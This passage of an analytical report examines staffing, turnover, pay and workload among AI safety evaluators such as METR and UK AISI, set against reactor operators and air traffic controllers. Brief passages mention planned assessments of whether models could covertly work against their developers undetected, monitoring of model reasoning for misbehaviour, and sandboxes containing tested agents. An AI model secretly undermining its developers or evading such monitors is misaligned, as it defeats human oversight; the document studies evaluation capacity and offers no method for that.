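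Referrals may also add to a team's shared blind spots, because staff tend to recommend people they already know.

### Whether evaluators take people from other safety work

Some people in the field worry that METR hires researchers who would otherwise do safety work elsewhere. If so, some of METR's growth would not add to the number of people in the field. Barnes has replied that she watches for this when hiring, and that only two or three of METR's employees had worked full time in technical AI safety before they joined.

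A critic recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been involved in AI safety for four to eight years, including former research fellows, doctoral students and grantmakers. Barnes conceded that she had first overstated her claim and limited it to full-time technical jobs, but she still held that METR had not much reduced the supply of technical staff. For comparison, she named 30 people at Anthropic who, as far as she could remember, had done technical safety work elsewhere for years.

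The two sides were partly counting different things. A doctoral student who joins METR has not left a safety job, but might have taken one a year later. METR's effect on other safety work depends on what its staff would have done otherwise, and their past jobs are only a rough guide to that. The comparison with Anthropic is also less informative than it seems, because Anthropic employs many more people than METR. Still, if both counts are roughly right, the companies have drawn a far larger number of experienced people away from other safety work than METR has.

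More recently, METR has recruited at least one very experienced researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whom it lists among its technical staff. He was already well known for his work at Redwood Research, the safety nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR. A move like this gives METR a skilled tester and keeps the skill in use, but it does not add a tester to the field.

### Teams dissolved and reorganised at OpenAI

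AI companies employ many more people than independent evaluators do. Reporters have followed departures from OpenAI's safety teams especially closely. Most of the teams OpenAI dissolved did research or gave advice. The important exception is Preparedness, the team responsible for tracking catastrophic risks such as AI helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Main work affected | Did the work include testing models for dangerous abilities? |
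|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment team dissolved | Research on making smarter-than-human AI safe | Not as its main job |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry moved from head of Preparedness to work on AI reasoning | Tracking catastrophic risks | Yes |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, who led alignment work, left for Anthropic | Making models follow human intentions | Not as its main job |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness team dissolved | Advice on preparing for more powerful AI | No |
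| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, who led safety, left | Safety work in general | Partly |
| Spring 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness | Tracking catastrophic risks | Yes |
| 2026 | Mission Alignment team dissolved | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | No |
| About the start of October 2026 | Three safety researchers fired | Alignment research, monitoring and an incident investigation | Partly |

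Two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team left the role in less than a year, though both stayed at the company. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI announced neither change when it happened. Candela replaced Mądry in July 2024, and Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, began managing the team day to day. By April 2025 Candela had become an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare, to return to coding after years as a manager.

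OpenAI then spread the preparedness work over several teams, with separate teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety measures. The change could make testing more robust, because the work no longer depends on a single team and its head, but it could also leave nobody who knows how all the tests fit together. An outsider cannot tell from an organisation chart which happened. Candela's move did not stop work on the second version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling these risks. He helped prepare it, and OpenAI published it in the same week that news of his move came out.

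OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which took over governance of this work, now changes its leader every year. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that the one-year terms were meant to balance continuity of knowledge with fresh perspectives. The arrangement is similar to the rotation of audit partners, but a year is short if a new leader needs several months to learn how the tests work.

The end of Superalignment shows that a departure may be a symptom of an existing problem. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. In remarks that the blog Instapundit quotes in *SKYNET SMILES*, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing resources and that its research had become harder to do. Someone who compared the team's output before and after he left would probably blame his departure for a decline that had begun earlier.

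Demand for testers seems to have grown while these teams disappeared. Companies and government institutes increasingly advertise for people who can build test systems, attack models and judge the results against risk thresholds. Fewer of the jobs have the title "AI safety engineer". The number of teams with "safety" or "alignment" in their names could therefore fall while the number of people who test models rises.

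### What public departures reveal about evaluation teams

Departures make the news when the person is famous or leaves with a warning. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the Hugging Face attack contributed to the resignation, which caught the attention of lawmakers. Testers who leave quietly for better pay don't get this coverage, even if they are harder to replace.

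Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI fired, guessed that the 1,386 people who signed a petition on slowing AI development made up 8% to 10% of the leading companies' employees, which would put their total staff at roughly 14,000 to 17,000. If one in ten leaves each year, there are at least 1,400 departures a year, and the press names only a small fraction of them. The reported cases can show why some people leave, but they are too few to use for estimating the departure rate.

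Company-wide retention rates, which investors sometimes publish, can hide heavy losses on a small evaluation team. If a company had 4,000 employees, 40 of whom ran evaluations, and in a year it lost half its evaluators but kept 90% of its other staff, its overall retention rate would be 89.6%. That is only 0.4 percentage points lower than if it had also kept 90% of its evaluators.

Where people go also matters. Schulman took his knowledge of alignment to Anthropic, which also does alignment work, but by February 2025 he had moved again, to the start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Weng joined the same start-up. Candela stayed at OpenAI but left its testing work, at least for a while. A turnover figure would count Schulman and Weng as losses to OpenAI but omit Candela, even though his move took a manager away from the evaluations.

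Testing as a whole suffers less when staff move from one evaluator to another than when they leave the field, because they still use their skill at finding flaws, though for a different employer.

### The dismissals at OpenAI and METR's access

There seems to be no public case in which a departure from an AI company clearly delayed, narrowed or ended a test. The closest is OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang shortly before 9 October 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, as he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni also worked on the investigation. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a description of Korbak and Balesni as lead authors on an influential paper about reading a model's written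 reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in public. Korbak said the company told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without giving details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot determine which account is correct.

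METR had published its report on the attack in late August, so the dismissals could not have affected that investigation, but the three feared they could affect the next one. Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

On 9 October, OpenAI said it was completing contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intended, but the first assessment covers only one training run. That run is OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

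Balesni's account suggests that the narrowing had begun before he left. He wrote that in the week of his departure he saw outside assessors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes him asking colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, since the company had already promised employee-like access. The dismissals may have further weakened METR's position by removing people inside OpenAI who argued for wider access, but nothing public shows that the agreement would have been broader if they had stayed.

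The dismissals could still reduce what outside testers learn. The three said that their former colleagues might become afraid to speak freely to outside safety groups. Even a fully staffed evaluator could then miss something. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

### New demand for the same few people

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes using an external auditor. At the time, METR was already saying that it could not hire enough people.

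Anthropic acted first and by 15 October had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. If METR still has 35 employees, these six are about a sixth of its staff.

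The agreements with other evaluators ask for less time or give less access.

| Evaluator | Company | Work | People or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's safety practices | Six people |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | A first assessment, with a second one under discussion |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers without being caught | Six people for four months |
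| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring training by analysing the inside of a model | An embedded team of researchers |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | A narrow review |

Apollo's assessment amounts to 24 person-months of work if all six people work on it full time. In that time, they have to assess four claims, including whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether red-teaming can make models do so. Apollo will publish two reports. If one of the six resigned halfway through and was not replaced, the team would lose two of its 24 person-months. The loss could be much larger if that person were the only one who understood the training data.

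METR also has a good deal of other work. It reported a test of Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September. In November it published a study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, which Anthropic says began well before the embedded evaluators and is separate from them, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data for that study, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

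Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of models already on the market. The update names 11 contributors, including Barnes, the chief executive, which is equal to nearly a third of METR's headcount in August. Contributors may have spent anywhere from a few days to several months on it, so the list does not measure workload, but it suggests that METR's larger projects draw on a sizeable share of its staff and that some of them probably have to work on several projects at once.

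In the study of Anthropic, METR's best guess was that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If new models needing a full test also arrive twice as often, a testing team of constant size has half as much time for each one, unless automation makes up the difference.

Six people may also be too few for the task at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that they would spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents and would leave some things unreviewed. He compared them with bank examiners, who work in larger resident teams with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

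Krell is right that METR cannot read everything, but neither can auditors of large companies, who choose samples and look harder where they expect trouble. Six people who can pick their own questions may learn more than a larger team whose questions the company has picked. The comparison with banks is more worrying for continuity, because a bank regulator can send another examiner who knows the same procedures, whereas METR would have to take someone from another project.

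METR asked OpenAI for a broader assessment than it got, so the company's limits on scope and access seem to have narrowed the assessment more than a lack of staff did. If OpenAI later grants the access Altman promised, staffing could become the greater constraint. Putting six people in each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 testers, slightly more than METR's entire staff in August, including operations and policy staff. The accord does not require six people per company, and other evaluators could share the work, but they hire from much the same pool as METR.

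Outside assessors also take up the time of the companies' own safety staff. OpenAI's agreements provide for discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, and someone has to find the records and explain the systems. Korbak did this for the Hugging Face investigation. A company that works with several outside evaluators without expanding its own safety teams could end up doing less internal testing.

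Larger firms may ease the shortage. Anthropic is working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI company owned by the consulting firm Accenture, for model evaluations and adversarial testing. A big consultancy can move engineers between clients and recruit in large numbers. But if clients want testers who already know how to elicit dangerous capabilities, the consultancy will need to hire them from METR, Apollo and the government institutes, or train its own.

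Rules on independence will shrink the hiring pool. People who have worked at AI companies know the systems best, but they may own shares in a former employer or hope to return to it. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts free use of their models. An evaluator could also lose its independence by being bought. According to thezvi's account of a report in The Information, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. If the sale had gone ahead, OpenAI would have lost one of its four outside assessors, even if no Goodfire researcher had left.

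Under voluntary arrangements, a company that cannot find an evaluator in time can delay a release, shorten the test or release without an outside evaluation. A legal duty would remove the third option. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, which would replace a series of pilot projects with yearly work. If an evaluator takes four months to fill a post and the new hire takes six months to reach full output, as in the earlier example of a 20-person team, it would have to start recruiting by about March 2027 to have that person ready at the start of 2028.

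## Pay, qualifications and promotion compared with other high-stakes operational staff

Reactor operators and air traffic controllers are a useful comparison for AI testers because failures in all three jobs are rare and can harm many people who had no part in the work. But operators and controllers run a system minute by minute, while testers examine one and report to somebody else, who decides what to do. Hiring requirements also differ. A nuclear plant that loses a reactor operator has to find or train someone with a licence for that particular plant, whereas an AI evaluation organisation can replace a tester with anyone it thinks is good enough.

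In the table, operators' and controllers' pay is for May 2025 and covers everyone in the job. Testers' pay comes from 2026 job notices, so it shows what employers offer new staff. Pounds are converted at $1.30.

| | Reactor operator (US) | Air traffic controller (US) | METR technical staff (US) | UK AISI technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry requirement | High school diploma, then experience in a related plant or Navy job | Degree, relevant work experience or a mix of both; US citizenship | Strong software engineering, shown in work tests | Usually research on language models and publications; security checks |
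| Training | Formal technical training before the licence exam, often after years on site | Federal academy, then usually more than 12 months on the job | No set length | No set length |
| Licence | For one plant, valid for up to six years | Control tower certificate, or qualified and supervised work | None | None |
| Retesting | Operating test every year, written exam every two years | Performance exam twice a year, medical exam every year | None advertised | None advertised |
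| Minimum staffing | Set number of licensed operators on every shift | Limits on hours: 10 in a row, then 9 hours' rest | None advertised | None advertised |
| Pay | Median $122,890; middle 80% earn $98,634 to $149,302 | Median $148,080; middle 80% earn $78,420 to $215,610 | $285,548 to $503,116, base salary only | £65,000 to £145,000 ($84,500 to $188,500), including an allowance |
| Promotion | Senior operator, then plant manager or instructor | Trainee, certified controller, then positions with more responsibility | One job title for the whole pay range | Five pay levels, with posts from junior to principal |

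### How operators keep their licences

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators under *Subpart F—Licenses* of the federal regulations (eCFR). Each licence covers one plant and only the controls it names. It expires after six years, or earlier if the operator leaves the company that runs the plant. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, an operator who moves to another plant needs a new licence.

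To stay in practice, an operator must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Anyone who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before taking the controls again.

The rules also cover emergencies that an operator may never face. The standard training programme lists 27 operations and faults. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and the other 15 every two years, leaving out any that do not apply to their plant's design. They can use a simulator for any they do not perform at the plant.

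AI testers also need practice at tests that come up rarely. The AI Security Institute gives staff a stipend and five days off a year for learning, and METR offers a training budget. These benefits can go toward whatever staff want to learn, so they don't ensure that a specialist can still run a rare kind of test.

Plants have to keep each operator's exam papers, answers and results until the licence comes up for renewal. If AI evaluators kept similar records, they could check whether a tester's skill had faded and whether a team had weakened after someone left.

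Until March 1994, nuclear plant operators had to pass a requalification exam conducted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to its *Information Notice No. 95-24* (1995). Plants now usually give the exams themselves under an NRC-approved programme, though the NRC can step in and give its own. In the same notice, the NRC warned plants about weaknesses that inspectors had found in requalification programmes, so even a licensing system with regular exams needs someone to check it. Under current procedures, NRC inspectors aim to observe control rooms and training every quarter.

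Air traffic controllers face more frequent tests than reactor operators. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Air Traffic Controllers* reports that they take a job performance exam twice a year. Trainees start by giving pilots basic flight and airport information and move to more responsible positions as they qualify. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires controllers to retire at 56 to prevent burnout. Employers can therefore predict some departures years in advance, whereas an AI testing team may get only a few weeks' notice.

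### Rules on the size of a crew

In 1980 the NRC told plants to keep one senior operator in the control room at all times except during cold shutdown. Plants therefore needed at least two on site, so that the shift supervisor could walk around the plant without leaving the control room uncovered. A 1983 rule required a minimum number of operators and senior operators on every shift.

A similar rule for an AI testing team might require two people who understand each test system. It would be harder to enforce than a control-room staffing rule, because an inspector would have to test whether the second person understands the system instead of just counting people. If the rule counted job titles, a team could comply by assigning a novice, who added very little in the earlier example of ten testers.

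A fixed number of operators suits plants that are much alike. For newer reactor types, the plant's owner must instead propose and justify the number of operators and their qualifications. According to the eCFR, the owner must also describe how operators will get help from an engineer in "a situation not covered by procedures or training". The engineer must be familiar with the plant and have a suitable degree or professional licence. NRC guidance describes the result as a staffing level that fits the plant's design and the operators' workload. Once the NRC has approved the plan, the owner must maintain that level.

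This approach would suit AI testing better than a fixed crew. Before testing a model, an evaluator could list who will do the elicitation, who will read the transcripts, and who can take over if either is away. A government or developer could then see where the test depended on one person. The evaluator would also have to disclose changes to the list, such as when a tester resigned halfway through, or it would be of little use.

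### What METR pays

METR (2026) offers a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116 for a member of technical staff, a post that mainly involves running evaluations. It is open to paying very experienced and exceptional researchers much more. The bottom of the range is more than twice the median pay of a reactor operator and about a third more than the 90th percentile of controllers' pay, $215,610.

Part of this difference reflects location. METR's jobs are in Berkeley, one of the most expensive parts of the United States, while plants and control towers are spread across the country. METR also competes for software engineers, who can work in many industries, whereas a reactor operator's licence can't be used at another plant.

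METR has raised its advertised pay over time. An older, undated notice offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000. A later copy of what appears to be the current research post offered $250,000 to $450,000. The current range is higher still, with the bottom 59% and the top 20% above those in the older notice. METR may have had to pay more for people with little experience, or it may have stopped advertising for them. The posts also differ, so some of the rise may come from a change in the work.

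METR advertises higher pay for a security engineer than for testers. A job-board copy of its ad for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security* lists a salary range of $328,000 to $579,000, about 15% more than the evaluation post at both ends. The engineer would build the barriers that contain the AI agents METR tests, including early versions of unreleased models.

The security engineer needs at least seven years' experience, and METR asks for eight in a cloud engineer who would maintain its test infrastructure. It sets no minimum for the people who run the evaluations. A minimum would make little sense in such a young field. METR dates the first independent safety evaluations to its own informal work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2022, so almost nobody could have more than about four years' experience. METR therefore has to judge these candidates by work tests and a trial instead.

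### How UK AISI builds its salaries

Most salary offers at UK AISI are between £65,000 and £145,000. Each salary combines a base with a technical allowance, which raises specialists' pay far above the base. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base, but none of the allowance, into the employee's pension.

In an earlier notice, the AI Security Institute offered £145,000 at level 7, the top of the scale, with a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. A 28.97% pension contribution on that base would have been about £19,900. The current scale has the same total, but the base is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, so the contribution is about £21,600.

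| Level | Salary in both notices | Earlier base | Current base | Current pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £21,600 |

The institute raised base pay by 8% to 12%, depending on the level, but cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds, so total salaries did not change. At level 7 the only gain was about £1,700 a year in pension contributions. An 8.5% rise in base pay could easily give the false impression that the institute had become more competitive. Prices have kept rising, so those salaries are now worth less.

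The split also makes the pension less generous than the percentage suggests. If the institute paid 28.97% of the full £145,000, it would contribute about £42,000, nearly twice its actual contribution.

At $1.30 to the pound, the top salary and pension contribution together come to about $217,000. That is about $69,000 less than the lowest base salary METR advertises for its evaluation post, and METR also matches employees' retirement savings up to 8% of salary. British salaries are generally lower than American ones, and a tester who moved from London to Berkeley would face higher costs. The gap matters mainly for testers who are willing to move.

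A level 3 tester at UK AISI earns less than a typical American reactor operator, but that shows little about whether the job is well paid in Britain. British controllers would be a fairer comparison.

### Why the important gap is with AI developers

For a tester who is thinking about leaving, the realistic alternative is usually a job at an AI company rather than at a nuclear plant, so the pay of operators and controllers has almost no effect on whether a testing team can keep its staff.

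METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies. But an older notice still in its job feed compares its pay with that of technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area "excluding equity", meaning shares in the employer. METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to give. If, for illustration, METR and an AI developer both offered an engineer a $400,000 salary, and the developer added shares worth $300,000 a year, METR's offer would be worth only 57% of the developer's. The shares could turn out to be worth far more or nothing.

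The American government is less able than METR to compete for staff on pay. METR's top base salary alone is 44% higher than the $350,000 that IFP estimates for a CAISI technical employee's salary, benefits and other expenses combined.

In air traffic control, by contrast, the government pays more than the private sector. The federal government employs 92% of American controllers and pays them a median of $156,250, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those at firms that provide support services to air transport earn a median of $83,890. The government probably pays more because it runs the busier and more complex facilities. A federal controller who wants to stay in the profession therefore has little to gain from moving to the private sector, whereas a government AI tester could often double their salary there.

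Visa and nationality rules, as well as pay, affect whom an employer can hire. Most American companies must enter a lottery for H-1B visas, the usual route for skilled foreign workers. METR is exempt as a nonprofit, so it may be able to hire a foreign researcher whom a richer company cannot bring into the country. UK AISI may hire people of any nationality for some posts, although it could not sponsor visas in its recent search for team leaders.

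Salaried posts are also a poor guide to what contract testers earn. METR invites contractors to offer their services through a general form that gives no pay rate. A contractor who earns a good hourly rate for a rare skill may still have no work between tests, so their annual income could be far below that of a salaried tester or a licensed operator. Contractors may also miss out on benefits. UK AISI offers its pension contributions and learning days to direct employees, and people on other terms, such as a loan from another employer, may get something different.

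### Promotion

Reactor operators have a clear career path. They usually start as unlicensed operators, qualify for a licence, and may later become senior operators who supervise the control room. Senior operators can go on to manage the plant or train other operators. The instructor's job is especially useful for skill continuity because experienced operators can advance by passing on what they know.

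UK AISI has the more visible career ladder of the two AI employers. Each step up its pay scale brings a rise of at least £10,000, and the Misuse Red Team recruits research scientists at junior, senior, staff and principal levels. In *Workstream Lead*, the AI Security Institute offers £125,000 to £135,000 at level 6 for leading a research team, and expects new entrants to start at the bottom of the band. Level 7 pays more, so an outstanding researcher may be able to earn more than the head of a team. That should help the institute avoid pushing good testers into management jobs they don't want.

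Level 7, however, has a single salary, so a person who reaches it cannot get another rise unless the institute changes the scale or makes an exception. Moving from level 6 to level 7 also adds nothing to the pension, because both levels have the same base. The institute's most experienced testers, who are likely to have the best outside offers, therefore have the least to gain by waiting for a rise.

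A team leader's duties also take time away from testing. The institute expects its workstream leads to set a research strategy, build a team, oversee its work and deal with government officials, companies and universities. It also wants them to have mentored junior staff. Promoting the best tester to this post could weaken the tests in the short run, although the team might gain more if that person taught several others.

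METR's promotion path is harder to see from outside. It has merged its adverts for research engineers, scientists and leaders of research streams into one post, a member of technical staff. The top of the pay range is 76% higher than the bottom, so the title covers large differences in seniority. METR pays for coaching for managers and may well have clear internal rules for moving through the range, but candidates cannot tell from the advert how long a rise takes or whether a tester has to manage people to earn $500,000.

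### Why a reactor licence would not suit an AI tester

A licence certifies that someone can operate a known system. A reactor changes slowly, and when its owner alters the design or procedures, the requalification programme has to keep operators up to date. The plant's procedures contain the correct response to most faults, so an examiner can compare an operator's actions with that response.

AI models change much faster than reactors. A tester who passed an exam six years ago, the normal term of a reactor operator's licence, would have qualified when GPT-3 was OpenAI's latest model. Even the two-year cycle for written exams would be too slow, because AI safety tests can become outdated sooner. A licence limited to a single system, like a reactor operator's, would lapse whenever a developer released a new model.

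An examiner would also struggle to define the right answer, because testers look for flaws that nobody has described. METR wants people who are undaunted when "no-one has done this before". If a syllabus taught every candidate the same known attacks, they could share the same blind spots, and a team of them would be less likely to find a new flaw.

The field's small size also makes an exam for AI testers harder to set up. The United States has about 5,200 reactor operators and 24,000 air traffic controllers, enough to support examiners, instructors and simulators. METR and UK AISI together have fewer than 200 technical staff. The people best able to write and mark the exam are largely those who should be running the tests, so every week they spent on it would add to the staff shortage.

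A compulsory licence could also keep out good testers. Some of the most successful attackers in public contests might have neither a degree nor publications, and a long course would discourage people who already have well-paid jobs. Reactor operators accept years of training partly because they can't work in the control room without a licence. An AI tester who didn't want to take the exam could join a developer's research team and earn more.

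### The case for certification anyway

Governments and companies that hire evaluators need a way to tell which are competent. New firms are likely to enter the market once the annual audits in Illinois begin. A buyer with no expertise may choose the cheapest firm, and a developer may prefer one that rarely finds flaws. Certification would at least exclude firms whose staff cannot find flaws that other testers find easily.

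Someone who applies to both METR and UK AISI has to prove the same skills twice, because each runs its own technical assessments and interviews. A certificate that both trusted could replace one or two of these steps and help fill vacancies sooner. It might also help people who learned to test models outside universities, since UK AISI's red team looks for a record of peer-reviewed publications.

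The exam would work best as a practical test. Examiners could hide flaws in a model and count how many each candidate found. Changing the flaws every year would avoid a fixed syllabus, but chance would affect the results unless the exam contained many flaws.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a skilled tester has a 10% chance of finding any one flaw and a novice has a 2% chance. If a test has 30 independent flaws and the pass mark is two, 82% of skilled testers and 12% of novices would pass. With 60 flaws and a pass mark of three, about 95% of skilled testers and 12% of novices would pass. Easier flaws would give more reliable results but would be worse at identifying people who can find difficult ones.

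Even a good exam would measure one person on one day, but much of an evaluation's reliability depends on the team, including whether someone checks the sandbox, reads the transcripts and notices a software defect. METR has contributed to two standards for evaluation methods, STREAM and AEF-1. Such standards cover more of the team's work than an individual licence would, and evaluators can revise them without retraining everyone. But a weak team can follow a sound method and still find nothing, so standards would complement a test of skill but not replace it.

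A certificate can also remain valid after the skill behind it is lost, as happened in some of the Pentagon's red teams. The reactor rules' requirement for recent practice is a partial remedy. An AI evaluator could require testers who have not run a particular kind of study for a year to run one under supervision before leading another. This would need no national exam or agreed syllabus, and it would apply to the rare tests for which skill decay is most worrying.

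A short-lived voluntary certificate, combined with a practice rule and a staffing plan for each major test, therefore seems more promising than a licence. Employers could try the certificate with a few dozen testers and compare the exam results with their own hiring decisions. If people who passed were no better at finding flaws than those who failed, employers could drop the exam before any law depended on it.

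## What testers say about workload, training, promotion and strain

Job notices list pay and entry requirements but include little about daily work, so researchers and reporters have had to ask testers about it. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) studied people who red-team AI models, moderate online content or label data. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed people in China who do or manage red-teaming, including two at firms that sell it as a service. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on industry staff who work on responsible AI, a much wider group than testers. The most recent accounts come from testers who spoke to Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

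| Source | Date | Method and sample | AI red-teamers in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Survey and interviews in June to August 2023 | Survey of 67 people, interviews with 22, then workshops with 14 | 9 in the survey, 7 in the interviews |
| Ren and colleagues | Published in 2025 | Interviews with 17 people | 5 in-house, 2 at contractors, 3 engineers who also red-team, 5 researchers |
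| Deng and colleagues | Studies from 2019 to August 2025 | Review of 161 studies, 106 of which used interviews | No separate count |
| Axios | July 2026 | Press interviews, number not given | Mostly unnamed |

The samples are small, and both interview studies recruited some participants through other participants, so people from the same circles may be overrepresented. Both also recruited people who were still doing the work. Anyone who had quit over the workload or the material would be missing, so these studies may understate the problems that make people leave.

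### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one connection with other testers, and its usage cap meant they ran out of requests before finishing a large test.

Better tests were also getting too expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that building it responsibly would mean buying such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, ten flaws would cost about as much as employing one or two technical staff for a year, based on IFP's estimate of staff costs at CAISSI.

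Complaints about time predate the Axios report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report that developers demanded results on "razor-thin" timelines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reports that outside organisations rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch, and lists time among the limits that prevented a thorough assessment. Together, these reports suggest that testing windows have shrunk, but they don't follow the same testers and developers over time. Axios may have reached testers with unusually short windows.

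A few days is a short testing window by any standard evaluators have published. In 2024, UK AISI planned one to two weeks for even a light automated test. Automation may have shortened that since, but models now attempt tasks that take longer to run.

Red-teamers inside companies complained more about the volume of work. One told Zhang and colleagues that the company was shipping so many features that the team was "always overbooked", although it limited the number of sessions each week. Another expected a large increase in material and did not know how to keep up. Both spoke in 2023, when red-teaming was rarely a full-time job.

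Eleven participants told Ren and colleagues that red-teaming began only after the software was complete, and four said it sometimes began just before release. Flaws are expensive to fix by then, and managers did not always want to hear about them. A contract red-teamer said that on the fifth day of one test his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another contractor's team got into a weather-prediction system and paused its sensors, and furious managers ordered the team to stop. More staff would not have helped in either case, because managers would have given a larger team the same instruction.

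### Whether access limits testing more than staff do

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing windows, limited access and expensive tests all seem to arise because companies let outside testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Kalkar and colleagues similarly write that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who pays and what becomes public.

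If Chan is right, hiring more testers would achieve little. A team of twenty on a capped connection can send no more requests than a team of five. Some work, such as elicitation, is also hard to divide because testers usually need to see how one approach worked before they design the next. If each round takes two days, a five-day window allows only two rounds, however many people are on the team.

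The reply is that a short testing window hurts small teams most. A larger team could test cyber and biological abilities at the same time, read transcripts as they arrive, and prepare more tasks before the model arrives. The overbooked red-teamers' experience supports this view. They appear to have been testing their own employer's products, so they should have had easier access than an outsider, yet they still could not keep up.

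Both sides could be right about different teams, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer's cap allows an evaluator 300 attempts a day, and each tester can check 20 transcripts a day. Over five days, the evaluator can run 1,500 attempts. Six testers could check only 600 of the transcripts, so a higher cap would only leave more unread. Fifteen testers could check all 1,500, so a sixteenth would have nothing to read unless the developer raised the cap.

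| Change | Transcripts checked by 6 testers | Transcripts checked by 15 testers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 1,500 |
| Double the cap | 600 | 1,500 |
| Double the staff | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Double the window | 1,200 | 3,000 |

The team of 15 is limited by both staff and access, so it gains nothing from more of only one. Both teams would gain from a longer testing window. Testers therefore have reason to ask for more time whether they are short of people or access, and the complaints in Axios can't show which they lack. AI systems that screen transcripts would let each tester check more of them, which would make access the limit for smaller teams too.

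An evaluator could tell whether staffing or access limited its testing by recording how many requests were left at the end of each testing window and how many transcripts nobody had read. Unused requests and a backlog of transcripts would suggest a lack of staff. If testers had read everything and spent hours waiting for the request cap to reset, access would be the problem. Evaluators would need to keep these records for every test, because outsiders have an interest in blaming the developer, while managers who are recruiting would rather blame a shortage of people.

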